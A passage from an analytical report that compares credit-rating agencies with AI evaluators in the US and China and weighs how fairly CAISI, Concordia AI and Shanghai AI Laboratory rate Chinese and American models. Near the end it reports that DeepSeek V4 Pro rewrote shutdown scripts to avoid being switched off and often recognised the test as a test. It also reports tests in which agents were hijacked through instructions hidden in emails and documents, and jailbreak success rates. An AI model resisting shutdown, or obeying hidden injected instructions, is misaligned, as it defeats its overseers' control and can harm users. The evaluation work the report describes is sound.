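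By then Scope rated a large part of the market. The EU's markets regulator had ranked it second for coverage of sovereign and public-sector debt and third for corporate debt, according to Scope Ratings' *ECAI Guide* (2024). Scope attributes its acceptance to that coverage, the quality of its analysis and the robustness of its systems. This is the company's own account, but wide coverage gives an official user something to check. Two French banking groups, BPCE and Crédit Agricole, bought stakes in 2024, according to Scope Group. Their investment brought in money but also created a possible conflict of interest, because banks issue bonds and pledge them to the ECB.

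The ECB's list can make one agency's rating very important. For several years after the euro-area debt crisis, the Big Three all rated Portugal below investment grade. DBRS, founded in Canada, rated it just within investment grade, and that rating alone kept Portuguese government bonds eligible as security at the ECB.

DBRS is a better example than Scope of a rater winning official trust abroad, because the ECB is Scope's own central bank. But DBRS is from Canada, an ally of the euro-area countries. Scope is still a minor agency outside Europe. ISS Africa's *Can an African Credit Rating Agency overcome investor scepticism?* puts Scope's global market share below 1% and reports that Scope has not yet lowered borrowing costs for European issuers.

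### Africa's new agency

The Africa Credit Rating Agency (AfCRA) opened in Mauritius on October 7, 2026, nearly a decade after the African Union began work on credit ratings. Its backers want it to rate more African countries, since the Big Three rate only 32, and to correct grades they see as unfair. In 2024 African borrowers paid an average of about $9 a year for every $100 borrowed in international markets, compared with $6.50 in Latin America and $4.70 in emerging Asia, according to eNCA's *Africa launches own credit agency in bid for cheaper borrowing* (2026).

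The Africa Credit Rating Agency's designers have become stricter about independence. The African Peer Review Mechanism, the African Union body that oversaw the project, at first planned to include governments among the shareholders. The rules now forbid governments from owning shares, according to Xinhua's *AU-mandated Africa Credit Rating Agency officially launched in Mauritius* (2026). But the earlier plan also made lower borrowing costs one of the main measures of success, which would give the agency a reason to assign high grades regardless of who owns it.

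The peer review body also supported Afreximbank, a lender owned partly by African governments, when the bank protested a downgrade by Fitch. Megatrends Afrika's *Judging One's Own Credit* (2026) gives this as an example of how politically sensitive ratings can become.

Chatham House's *Why an African Credit Rating Agency isn't a good idea* (2025) makes the more basic objection that investors use ratings to compare, say, an African government with an Asian one, and a regional agency helps them compare only African borrowers with each other. This objection is weakened by the possibility that AfCRA will also rate borrowers outside Africa. Chatham House also predicts that AfCRA's grades will probably be higher than the Big Three's and that investors will doubt them for that reason. It accepts that the agency could be useful for local-currency debt, where foreign comparisons matter less and local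 knowledge matters more.

AfCRA is too new to have a track record. Its start slipped by about a year from the September 2025 date that Club of Mozambique had reported. A month after the launch, Orucho wrote in *Investors will have the final say on Africa's new credit rating agency* (2026) that the agency's impact would depend on whether investors trusted and used its ratings. Even the chair of the African Union Commission has warned that the agency alone would not greatly reduce the cost of capital, according to the UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Africa launches credit rating agency to address financing challenges* (2026).

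### India's CareEdge and the value of correct calls

CareEdge, an established Indian agency, began rating governments in October 2024. PTI's *CareEdge enters global rating space with launch of sovereign rating* reports that the agency gave India BBB+. That was two notches above the Big Three's grade at the time. CareEdge rated China A and the United States AA+.

CareEdge Global (2026) reports that by May 2026 it covered 45 countries and had counted 22 cases in which other global agencies moved towards its view. It also looked at the cost of credit default swaps, which insure investors against default. This cost fell for the group of countries that CareEdge had rated higher than its competitors did, including India, Portugal and Morocco. It stayed broadly stable for the group that CareEdge had rated lower, including the United States, France and China.

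Publishing a record like this is the right way for a new agency to seek trust, but CareEdge's record is weak evidence so far. The 22 cases are hard to interpret without knowing how often other agencies moved away from CareEdge's view. Insurance costs may also have had more room to fall for riskier countries when markets were calm, regardless of what CareEdge had said about them. An independent test would compare CareEdge's forecasts with those of the Big Three for the same countries over the same period.

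There are a few signs of foreign interest in CareEdge's grades. The COMESA Business Council, a business group for eastern and southern Africa, uses them to compare African governments in its report *Rating Africa*, though citing grades in a report doesn't commit anyone to lend money.

### What gets a new agency used abroad

Official recognition matters because investment rules often refer to particular agencies. allAfrica's *Africa's New Credit Agency* (2026) cites a study of 35 emerging economies by International Monetary Fund economists. The study found that reaching investment grade cut the extra interest governments paid by 36% more than their economic figures would predict. Upgrades within investment grade cut it by only 5–10%, and upgrades below investment grade had no measurable effect.

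Suppose S&P rates a government BB-minus and AfCRA rates it BBB, which is investment grade. A fund whose rules count only the Big Three's ratings still can't buy the bonds, even if its manager finds AfCRA's analysis more convincing. Such rules make it hard for a new agency to establish itself, because borrowers have little reason to pay for its ratings until investors and regulators use them, and regulators want to see a track record before they recognise it. Scope needed more than a decade to overcome this problem, and Megatrends Afrika notes that Japan Credit Rating Agency and DBRS also took many years.

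A newcomer needs a source of money during those years, and each source has drawbacks. Borrowers may demand better grades, and Dagong's customers learned they could buy them. Governments may expect loyalty, and banks that own shares in the agency have an interest in how it rates their own bonds. Selling the company to a larger agency solves the money problem, but the two no longer compete. Moody's now owns all of Global Credit Ratings, which had been the largest agency based in Africa.

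Foreign regulators also need to be able to inspect the agency. Better analysis could not have removed this obstacle for Dagong. A Chinese or American AI institute would face the same obstacle if its government classified its test records. For AI, the closest equivalent to the ECB's list would be a rule requiring government buyers in another country to consider the institute's ratings.

### Correcting a bias or adding another

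Dagong, CareEdge and Scope have all rated their home country or region higher than the Big Three did. When the ECB accepted Scope, whose home is the euro area, Scope rated Italy BBB+, one notch above S&P and Fitch and two above Moody's. The agencies differ more in how they rate countries outside their home regions. Dagong favoured China's allies, while CareEdge rated Portugal and Morocco generously for no obvious political reason.

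We can't tell from these gaps alone which side is wrong. If the Big Three had underrated India by two notches, CareEdge's BBB+ was right. S&P raised India by one notch in August 2025, which closed half of the gap. All of the Big Three have removed the top grade from the United States since Dagong did, the last of them in 2025. But the United States has not defaulted, and the Big Three still rate it far above the BBB+ that Dagong gave it in 2018.

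Researchers disagree about whether the Big Three rate African governments too low or too high. *Improving Financial Conditions in Africa*, a study by Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung with the Leibniz Institute for Economic Research, estimated that the ratings are 0.5 to 1 notch too low, according to ISS Africa. Kapstein and colleagues had found them about 0.9 notches too high. Moody's says that African governments have defaulted about as often as others with the same grade, though it is defending its own ratings. If AfCRA rates African governments one notch higher than the Big Three do, its grades will be between zero and half a notch too high by the first estimate, but 1.9 notches too high by the second, about double the Big Three's error.

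A rater with a known bias can still be informative when it goes against that bias. Analysts quoted by eNCA say AfCRA's first test is whether it will downgrade an African government. Suppose an investor thinks the agency is equally likely to be independent or politically controlled, and that an independent agency would downgrade a struggling government 60% of the time and a controlled one 10% of the time. After a downgrade, the investor should raise the chance that the agency is independent from 50% to 86%. If the agency leaves the rating unchanged, the investor should lower that chance from 50% to 31%.

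An agency gives stronger evidence of its independence when it is the first to downgrade its own side. Scope cut France's rating in October 2024, a month after announcing Crédit Agricole as a shareholder, but S&P and Fitch had already lowered France to the same grade. An AI institute could show its independence by disclosing a serious fault in a leading model from its own country before any foreign rater finds it.

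## How has the US government rated Chinese AI models, and are the ratings fair?

CAISI evaluates Chinese models on the president's orders. According to NIST, *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House issued in 2025, directs CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish its evaluations. CAISI must also look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI. Its current duties, according to NIST, include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

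CAISI published at least six assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026. As of early December, the latest one on NIST's list of CAISI's work covers GLM-5.3.

| Model | Developer | Published | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | DeepSeek | September 2025 | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political narratives |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | December 2025 | Capability, political narratives |
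| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | May 2026 | Capability, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | July 2026 | Capability, hijacking, jailbreaks, willingness to help with cyberattacks and sensitive biology |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Cyber capability, willingness to help with cyberattacks |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | September 2026 | Cyber capability |

Only the first DeepSeek evaluation and the GLM-5.2 assessment tested safeguards broadly. The V4 Pro evaluation contains no safety tests, so it rates only capability, though readers may mistake it for a safety rating. A less capable model is often safer, contrary to what the headlines suggest. For example, a model that is bad at building cyberattacks is less useful to criminals, but NIST's 2025 announcement counted DeepSeek's weakness at cyber tasks as a shortcoming.

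### DeepSeek in 2025

CAISI compared R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the 19 benchmarks, 13 measured performance. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1.

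DeepSeek did much worse on security. CAISI tested agents, which are models that act for a user on tasks such as reading email and running programs. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In these simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

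A ratio of 12 means little without the underlying rates. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that in one attack, R1 tried to leak two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models. In another, V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijack attempts, while the leading American model produced none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

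The difference in jailbreak compliance, 94% against 8%, is too large to be chance. Even if CAISI had tried only 30 requests on each side, the margin of error on that 86-point difference would have been about 13 points.

NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than "comparable U.S. models", but its evidence was that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. That model was GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The comparison supports the conclusion that a cheaper American alternative existed, but not that American models were cheaper in general.

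### The test of political narratives

CAISI also asked the models 190 free-response questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

NIST's announcement gives the ratio but not the rates, and the sampling error depends heavily on the rates. If a model echoes a narrative in a share p of its answers to n questions, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table applies this formula to three pairs of rates, each with a ratio of four, assuming 190 independent answers for each rate.

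| American models | DeepSeek models | 95% range for the gap | 95% range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0 to 6 points | 0.8 to 19 |
| 3% | 12% | 4 to 14 points | 1.6 to 9.8 |
| 6% | 24% | 11 to 25 points | 2.2 to 7.4 |

These ranges are probably too wide, because both sides answered the same questions and CAISI tested several models. Still, 190 questions are too few to establish that the ratio is four. If the true rates were as low as in the top row, the test could barely detect a difference.

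CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking suggests that the rates are higher than that, at least in Chinese. CAISI found that Kimi's and R1-0528's answers to questions in Chinese each agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points. Kimi's figure fell to 7% in English and was even lower in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded the set of questions by then and warned against comparing the scores with those in the DeepSeek report. But if the rate is near 26%, a fourfold gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

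The result supports the claim that DeepSeek's models repeat the Chinese government's line more often than American models do, especially in Chinese. It doesn't show that American models are politically neutral, because every question was about China. If a model repeated Washington's line on Iraq or Cuba, its score would not have dropped. A fairer test would ask matching questions about both governments. A US government office also decided which statements were misleading, and it would have difficulty persuading a Chinese reader that it decided impartially.

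CAISI calls its Kimi result a measure of censorship, but the score measures agreement with talking points. A model that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen massacre is censored, yet it might not agree with any talking points.

### How V4 Pro came out eight months behind

The 2025 report on DeepSeek compared models one benchmark at a time. For later models, CAISI combined the benchmarks into a single measure of ability, and CAISI (2026) used it to conclude that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

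1. CAISI records which tasks each model solved. The analysis covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks.
2. Each model has an unknown ability θ and each task an unknown difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73%.
3. A statistical program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded results. Cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics each get a fifth of the weight, and the benchmarks within a domain share its weight equally.
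4. CAISI converts the abilities to a points scale, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time.
5. CAISI plots each country's best models by release date and draws a straight line through them. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and the American line was also roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

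Sampling error adds little uncertainty. CAISI's margin of error on V4 Pro's score was 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose by 460 points in eight months, or about 57 points a month. At that rate, 28 points equal about two weeks of progress.

The choice of tests matters much more. Under the equal weighting, one abstract-reasoning benchmark counts for as much as three mathematics benchmarks together. The domains still don't have equal influence, because in this statistical model the amount a task reveals about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This value is 0.25 for a task with even odds and only 0.03 for one that an AI model solves 97% of the time. V4 Pro solved 96% or 97% of the problems on all three mathematics benchmarks, so its strength there could hardly raise its score. Its place depended mostly on the harder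 tests, on which it trailed.

This is statistically sensible, since a test that every model passes can't rank them. But using a single ability score also assumes that a model ahead in one domain is ahead in the others, apart from luck. V4 Pro doesn't fit that assumption well, because it slightly outscored Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in mathematics but was well behind it in abstract reasoning. The eight-month figure is therefore an average that hides how much V4 Pro's standing varies by domain.

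### Two months or eight?

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI's scores show why it estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind rather than two. All figures below are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
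| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46 | no score | 63 | 79 |

V4 Pro is close to Opus 4.6 on the first three tests and 14 to 17 points behind on the others, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. One possible explanation is contamination, which happens when a benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. That would inflate scores on public tests but not on those such as PortBench, whose tasks CAISI keeps private. Another is that DeepSeek reported the tests on which V4 Pro did well, as companies tend to do.

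The scores of GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, follow almost the same pattern as V4 Pro's. Both models do respectably on the familiar public tests and worse on PortBench and the hacking puzzles. This is evidence against the idea that DeepSeek cheated, and also against the suspicion that CAISI designed PortBench to embarrass Chinese models. The simplest explanation is that the familiar tests have become too easy to separate good models from the best ones. If so, DeepSeek and CAISI could both be reporting honest numbers.

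The hacking comparison is the least certain of these, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 puzzles and estimated the rest of its score. The PortBench gap is more certain: V4 Pro is 34 points behind GPT-5.5, with a margin of error of about 12 points, based on the standard errors in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

### A mixed verdict on GLM-5.2

That assessment, published in July 2026, contains CAISI's most detailed safety tests of a Chinese model since 2025, and the results were much better for the developer. CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyber capability it matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and UK AISI found the same on its own narrow cyber tasks.

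CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and none worked. It then used an automated system to invent attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models. This second experiment covered a single type of attack, repeated five times, so the results are only approximate.

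GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack from a known software flaw and were worded without any sign of criminal intent. Ten tasks is a small sample: a model that refused a quarter of such requests would still refuse none of the ten about 6% of the time. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI graded those answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer would have counted against the model as much as a correct one.

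At that point Z.ai had published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hijacking, safeguards or cyber capability, so CAISI's report gave people choosing a model information that the developer had not.

Within weeks, Moonshot's Kimi K3 set another new high for open-weight models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models, according to NIST. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 flaws on average. In September, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues reported.

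### Is CAISI partisan?

CAISI's measurements look fair. Its choice of what to publish, and some of the language around the results, favours the American side.

The best evidence on measurement comes from tests that both CAISI and the models' Chinese developers ran. CAISI reran some of the developers' tests to check that it had set the models up properly. It reproduced DeepSeek's score for V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond, and Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics benchmark. On ExploitBench, CAISI's joint assessment with UK AISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24%, and Z.ai reported almost exactly the same score for that model the following month, when it launched GLM-5.3. CAISI's earlier run, on its own version of the test, had given 21%. If CAISI had the kind of home bias that Fuchs and Gehring measured in credit ratings, it would consistently score Chinese models lower than their developers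 do, and there is little sign of that here.

These checks are limited because GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice exam, and a model can be set up correctly for an exam but badly for long tasks that require tools. CAISI ran all the models in the same basic agent software with fixed budgets, which is even-handed but could still suit some models better than others. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for similar reasons.

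CAISI has also made choices that helped Chinese developers. It used Z.ai's recommended prompt for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and the scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt. It also published Z.ai's claims next to its own findings. It agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but disputed that it matched the newest Claude models.

The cost results for V4 Pro are even harder to reconcile with a campaign against Chinese AI. Seven months after announcing that DeepSeek cost more than its American rivals, CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model close enough in both price and performance to compare, and the figures cover only tasks that both models solved. This finding is also narrow, but it contradicts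 CAISI's earlier headline.

A Chinese developer could reasonably object to private test questions. DeepSeek can't check PortBench for errors, and Z.ai can't see the 30 malicious requests that its model received. CAISI has a good reason to keep the questions secret, because developers could train their models on any it released. The verdict on V4 Pro, at least, doesn't depend on trusting CAISI's secret tests. The hacking puzzles are public, and the private ARC-AGI-2 questions belong to the ARC Prize Foundation, an independent organisation. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by about as much on those two tests as on PortBench. No such cross-check exists for GLM-5.2's results on the hijacking and safeguard tests that CAISI wrote itself.

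CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results. If so, it could not have dropped tests on which the Chinese model did well. Readers have to trust that claim unless CAISI publishes a dated list of benchmarks in advance. The set also changes between reports. The main results for GLM-5.2, two months later, had no abstract-reasoning test. One chart in the V4 Pro evaluation shows DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside the CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged, but leaves out the mathematics tests on which it did well. The eight-month estimate uses the full set, but readers who look only at the chart will get a worse impression of V4 Pro.

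The summary of Kimi K2 Thinking is slanted in a similar way. It describes the model as "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. In CAISI's table, Kimi scored 14 percentage points higher than DeepSeek V3.1 on one of the two cyber benchmarks and about seven points higher on each mathematics benchmark. The summary also notes that Kimi was worse than Opus 4 at cyber and software tasks, but omits that it beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests and on graduate-level science.

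Lutnick's 2025 warning against foreign AI went much further than the evidence. CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, and those tests can't show anything about French or Korean models. CAISI's later reports include no statement from a cabinet secretary and use drier language. For example, CAISI described GLM-5.2 as "probably" the most capable open-weight model and "potentially more robust" than its Chinese rivals.

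Selective publication is harder to fix. NIST's list includes five assessments of Chinese models. The similar test of an American model on the list dates from before June 2025, when Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI. A reader who follows CAISI's work will therefore learn about Chinese models' faults and see American models mainly as the standard of comparison. That picture would be lopsided even if every number were right. The comparisons do include results that reflect badly on the safety of American models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2, which made Mythos Preview by far the more dangerous model in the wrong hands.

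For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI also tested American models in two forms. It used versions without system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, for the capability tests and versions with them for the safety tests. American models therefore got the more favourable setting each time, and no ordinary customer can have both at once. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added filters for both sets of tests.

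CAISI explains these choices in an appendix, and each makes sense for its own purpose. For instance, running GLM-5.2 without added filters shows what people get when they host it themselves. But many customers use Z.ai's own service, where CAISI acknowledges that safety results could differ. Its comparison therefore mixes the question of whether Chinese models are less safe than American ones with the question of whether a bare model is less safe than a commercial service with filters. CAISI could separate them by testing Z.ai's hosted service against Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and GLM-5.2 against an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss on the same servers.

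## How do Chinese institutions rate American and Chinese models?

China's government testers mostly rate Chinese models, and they usually withhold the models' names. Comparisons with American models come from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, neither of which is part of a ministry. In Concordia's first comparison, published in late 2025, the two model families with consistently low risk were both American.

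### Who does the testing

CnAISDA presents itself abroad as China's version of an AI safety institute, but it doesn't test models. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began worrying about advanced AI in the late 2010s. Their cause gained respectability when prominent Chinese experts took part in Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. After Britain and the United States set up testing institutes, the group wanted a Chinese body that could talk to them. CnAISDA debuted in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris.

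CnAISDA's leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. Singer and colleagues describe it as a coalition of existing institutions, which spares the government from choosing one official tester and puts no new requirements on Chinese developers. They found its leaders' claim of government support credible, but the exact relationship was unclear. CnAISDA mainly represents China in talks with foreign institutes, though it is still not a member of the International Network of government testing bodies. In July 2026 it organised a closed-door workshop on AI evaluation and standards, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

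Several of CnAISDA's members do test models, and so do some bodies outside it.

| Body | Tie to the state | What it rates |
|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Research academy under the industry ministry | Chinese models, mostly anonymised |
| National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre | Led by the industry ministry | Began building a benchmark in July 2026 |
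| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Government-backed research centre | Runs FlagSafe, a model security platform |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Chinese and American models |
| Concordia AI | Describes itself as an independent social enterprise | Chinese and American models |

The Beijing academy launched FlagSafe in May 2026 with several universities and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The platform combines research on simulated attacks, defences and models' internal workings, according to Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026).

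The Shanghai laboratory is outside the ministries but has ties to the government. Its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs the AI safety working group that TC260, China's main standards committee for AI safety, set up in March 2026. The vice-chairs include people from the national cybersecurity response team, CAICT and a research institute of the public security ministry, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

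The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that China's party-state does not tolerate independent centres of power. If that is right, even Concordia can publish only what officials will tolerate, though its published ratings show that they have tolerated quite a lot.

### How Concordia's risk index works

Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight.

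In each area, a model gets a capability score for what it could do and a safety score for how well its safeguards and behaviour hold up. The risk index rises with capability and falls with safety. As a simplified example, if risk were capability multiplied by the share of harmful requests a model answers, a model with a capability of 80 that answers 10% of them would have a risk of 8. A weaker model with a capability of 50 that answers 60% would be riskier, at 30.

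On an index of this kind, being bad at cyberattacks counts in a model's favour, whereas CAISI had counted it against DeepSeek.

The first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest risk index of any model rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, accounted for most of the riskiest combinations of high capability and low safety. They were far more capable than other models but no better protected.

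Safeguards were weak across the industry. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time. On MASK, a test of whether models make statements they don't believe, only four models scored above 80 out of 100.

### A Beijing rater puts American models first

The GPT and Claude families had low and stable risk indices in all four areas. Three Chinese families, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, became riskier and then safer again in cyber, biology and chemistry. On StrongReject, which uses 31 jailbreak methods, 40% of models scored above 80, but only GPT and Claude models did so consistently.

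GPT and Claude are capable enough to do damage, so they needed good safeguards to get a low risk index. OpenAI's o4-mini was one of four models that beat human experts at finding mistakes in biology lab procedures, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of two that beat them at planning gene-cloning experiments.

The result is the opposite of the home bias that Fuchs and Gehring found in sovereign ratings. A rater that wanted to flatter Chinese developers would not have published it. The authorities did not suppress it either. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, covered the platform, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

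But the result doesn't show that American models are safer as a group. Risk from Grok, the model family from Elon Musk's xAI, rose sharply in the loss-of-control tests. Anthropic and xAI are both American companies, so the gap between them is a reason not to treat nationality as the cause.

A Beijing consultancy might also find fault with Chinese models for reasons other than honesty. Concordia sells advice on AI safety, and Chinese developers who learn that they are behind have more reason to buy it. Several of its tests come from the United States, such as CyBench from Stanford and CyberSecEval 2 from Meta, and American developers may have had more practice with them. Because GPT and Claude models are closed, Concordia could reach them only through their developers' services, where filters may have blocked some harmful requests before the model answered. That explanation has limits, since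 Concordia found open-weight models about as safe as closed ones in most areas.

None of this makes the scores wrong, and sceptics can rerun many of the benchmarks because they are public. The result doesn't fully address CNAS's argument, though, because none of Concordia's four areas covers politics. Officials have allowed a Chinese organisation to say that Claude resists jailbreaks better than Qwen, which is very different from letting it measure how Qwen answers questions about Tiananmen.

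### Do later editions agree?

Concordia AI's later headline findings are about trends rather than differences between countries. In May 2026, its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, summarized the report for the first quarter as showing that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform in July, and in August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

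A severalfold rise is far larger than the 17–50% increases in the first report. Some of it could come from changes to the platform rather than to the models, so the figures can't safely be compared directly. They also don't show whether GPT and Claude have kept their lead. For now, the claim that Concordia rates American model families safest applies only to models from 2025.

More recent evidence comes from a single report, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026). It compared a new version of V4 Pro with its predecessor, two other Chinese models (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It included the safety tests that CAISI's evaluation of the earlier V4 Pro left out.

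Concordia tested the platform's usual four areas plus harmful manipulation. In all five, the new version's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models. Concordia stressed that lower capabilities do not necessarily make a model less risky to deploy. V4 Pro could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but could not on its own carry out a complete attack on a live target.

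Its safeguards were better than its predecessor's, but still fragile. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Concordia also tested the model with and without guardrails, which are protections a company can add around a model. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

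Testing models with and without guardrails avoids a problem in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which compared a Chinese model without filters to American services that had them. With guardrails on, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. That comparison excludes GPT-5.6 Sol, the only American model in the group, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek has caught up with OpenAI. V4 Pro was still clearly behind the other models on one measure, declining to persuade people on harmful topics.

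Concordia warns that V4 Pro often recognised the shutdown test as a test. The shutdown figures may therefore not show how the model would behave if someone really tried to switch it off.

### Paid by the developer

DeepSeek commissioned that assessment. According to Concordia, the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. These are sensible protections, and the report contains plenty of unflattering findings.

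These protections don't remove the conflict of interest found in credit ratings, where borrowers pay for most of the Big Three agencies' work. A fee fixed in advance stops DeepSeek from paying more for a better grade this time, but Concordia may still want to be hired again. One harsh report is some evidence that the protections work, but a better test would be whether developers keep hiring Concordia after several harsh reports.

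Concordia also has a working relationship with Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the models in the comparison. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), published that same month, sets out a joint approach to the risks of open-weight models. Five of the contributors were from Concordia and three from Z.ai. Such ties are not unique to China, since CAISI also has agreements with American developers.

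Some foreign officials have taken Concordia's experience seriously. In 2026 the European AI Office chose it as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence to require of outside evaluators. The selection criteria included experience in evaluating general-purpose models, though the invitation does not mean that the office accepts Concordia's ratings.

### Shanghai's green, yellow and red zones

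In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk study that sorted models into zones instead of ranking them. For each danger, its researchers set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. A model in the green zone is fit for routine use with monitoring. One in the yellow zone needs stronger protections and controlled release, and one in the red zone should not be developed or released further until the risk comes down. The researchers covered seven areas, from cyberattacks to collusion between AI agents, and placed every recent model in the green or yellow zone.

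A rater assigns a zone by comparing a model with a threshold rather than with a foreign rival. The rater therefore can't make its own country's models look good by choosing weak foreign ones to compare them with, as critics might suspect of a report built around national comparisons. But someone still has to set the thresholds, and a lenient yellow line would make every model look safe.

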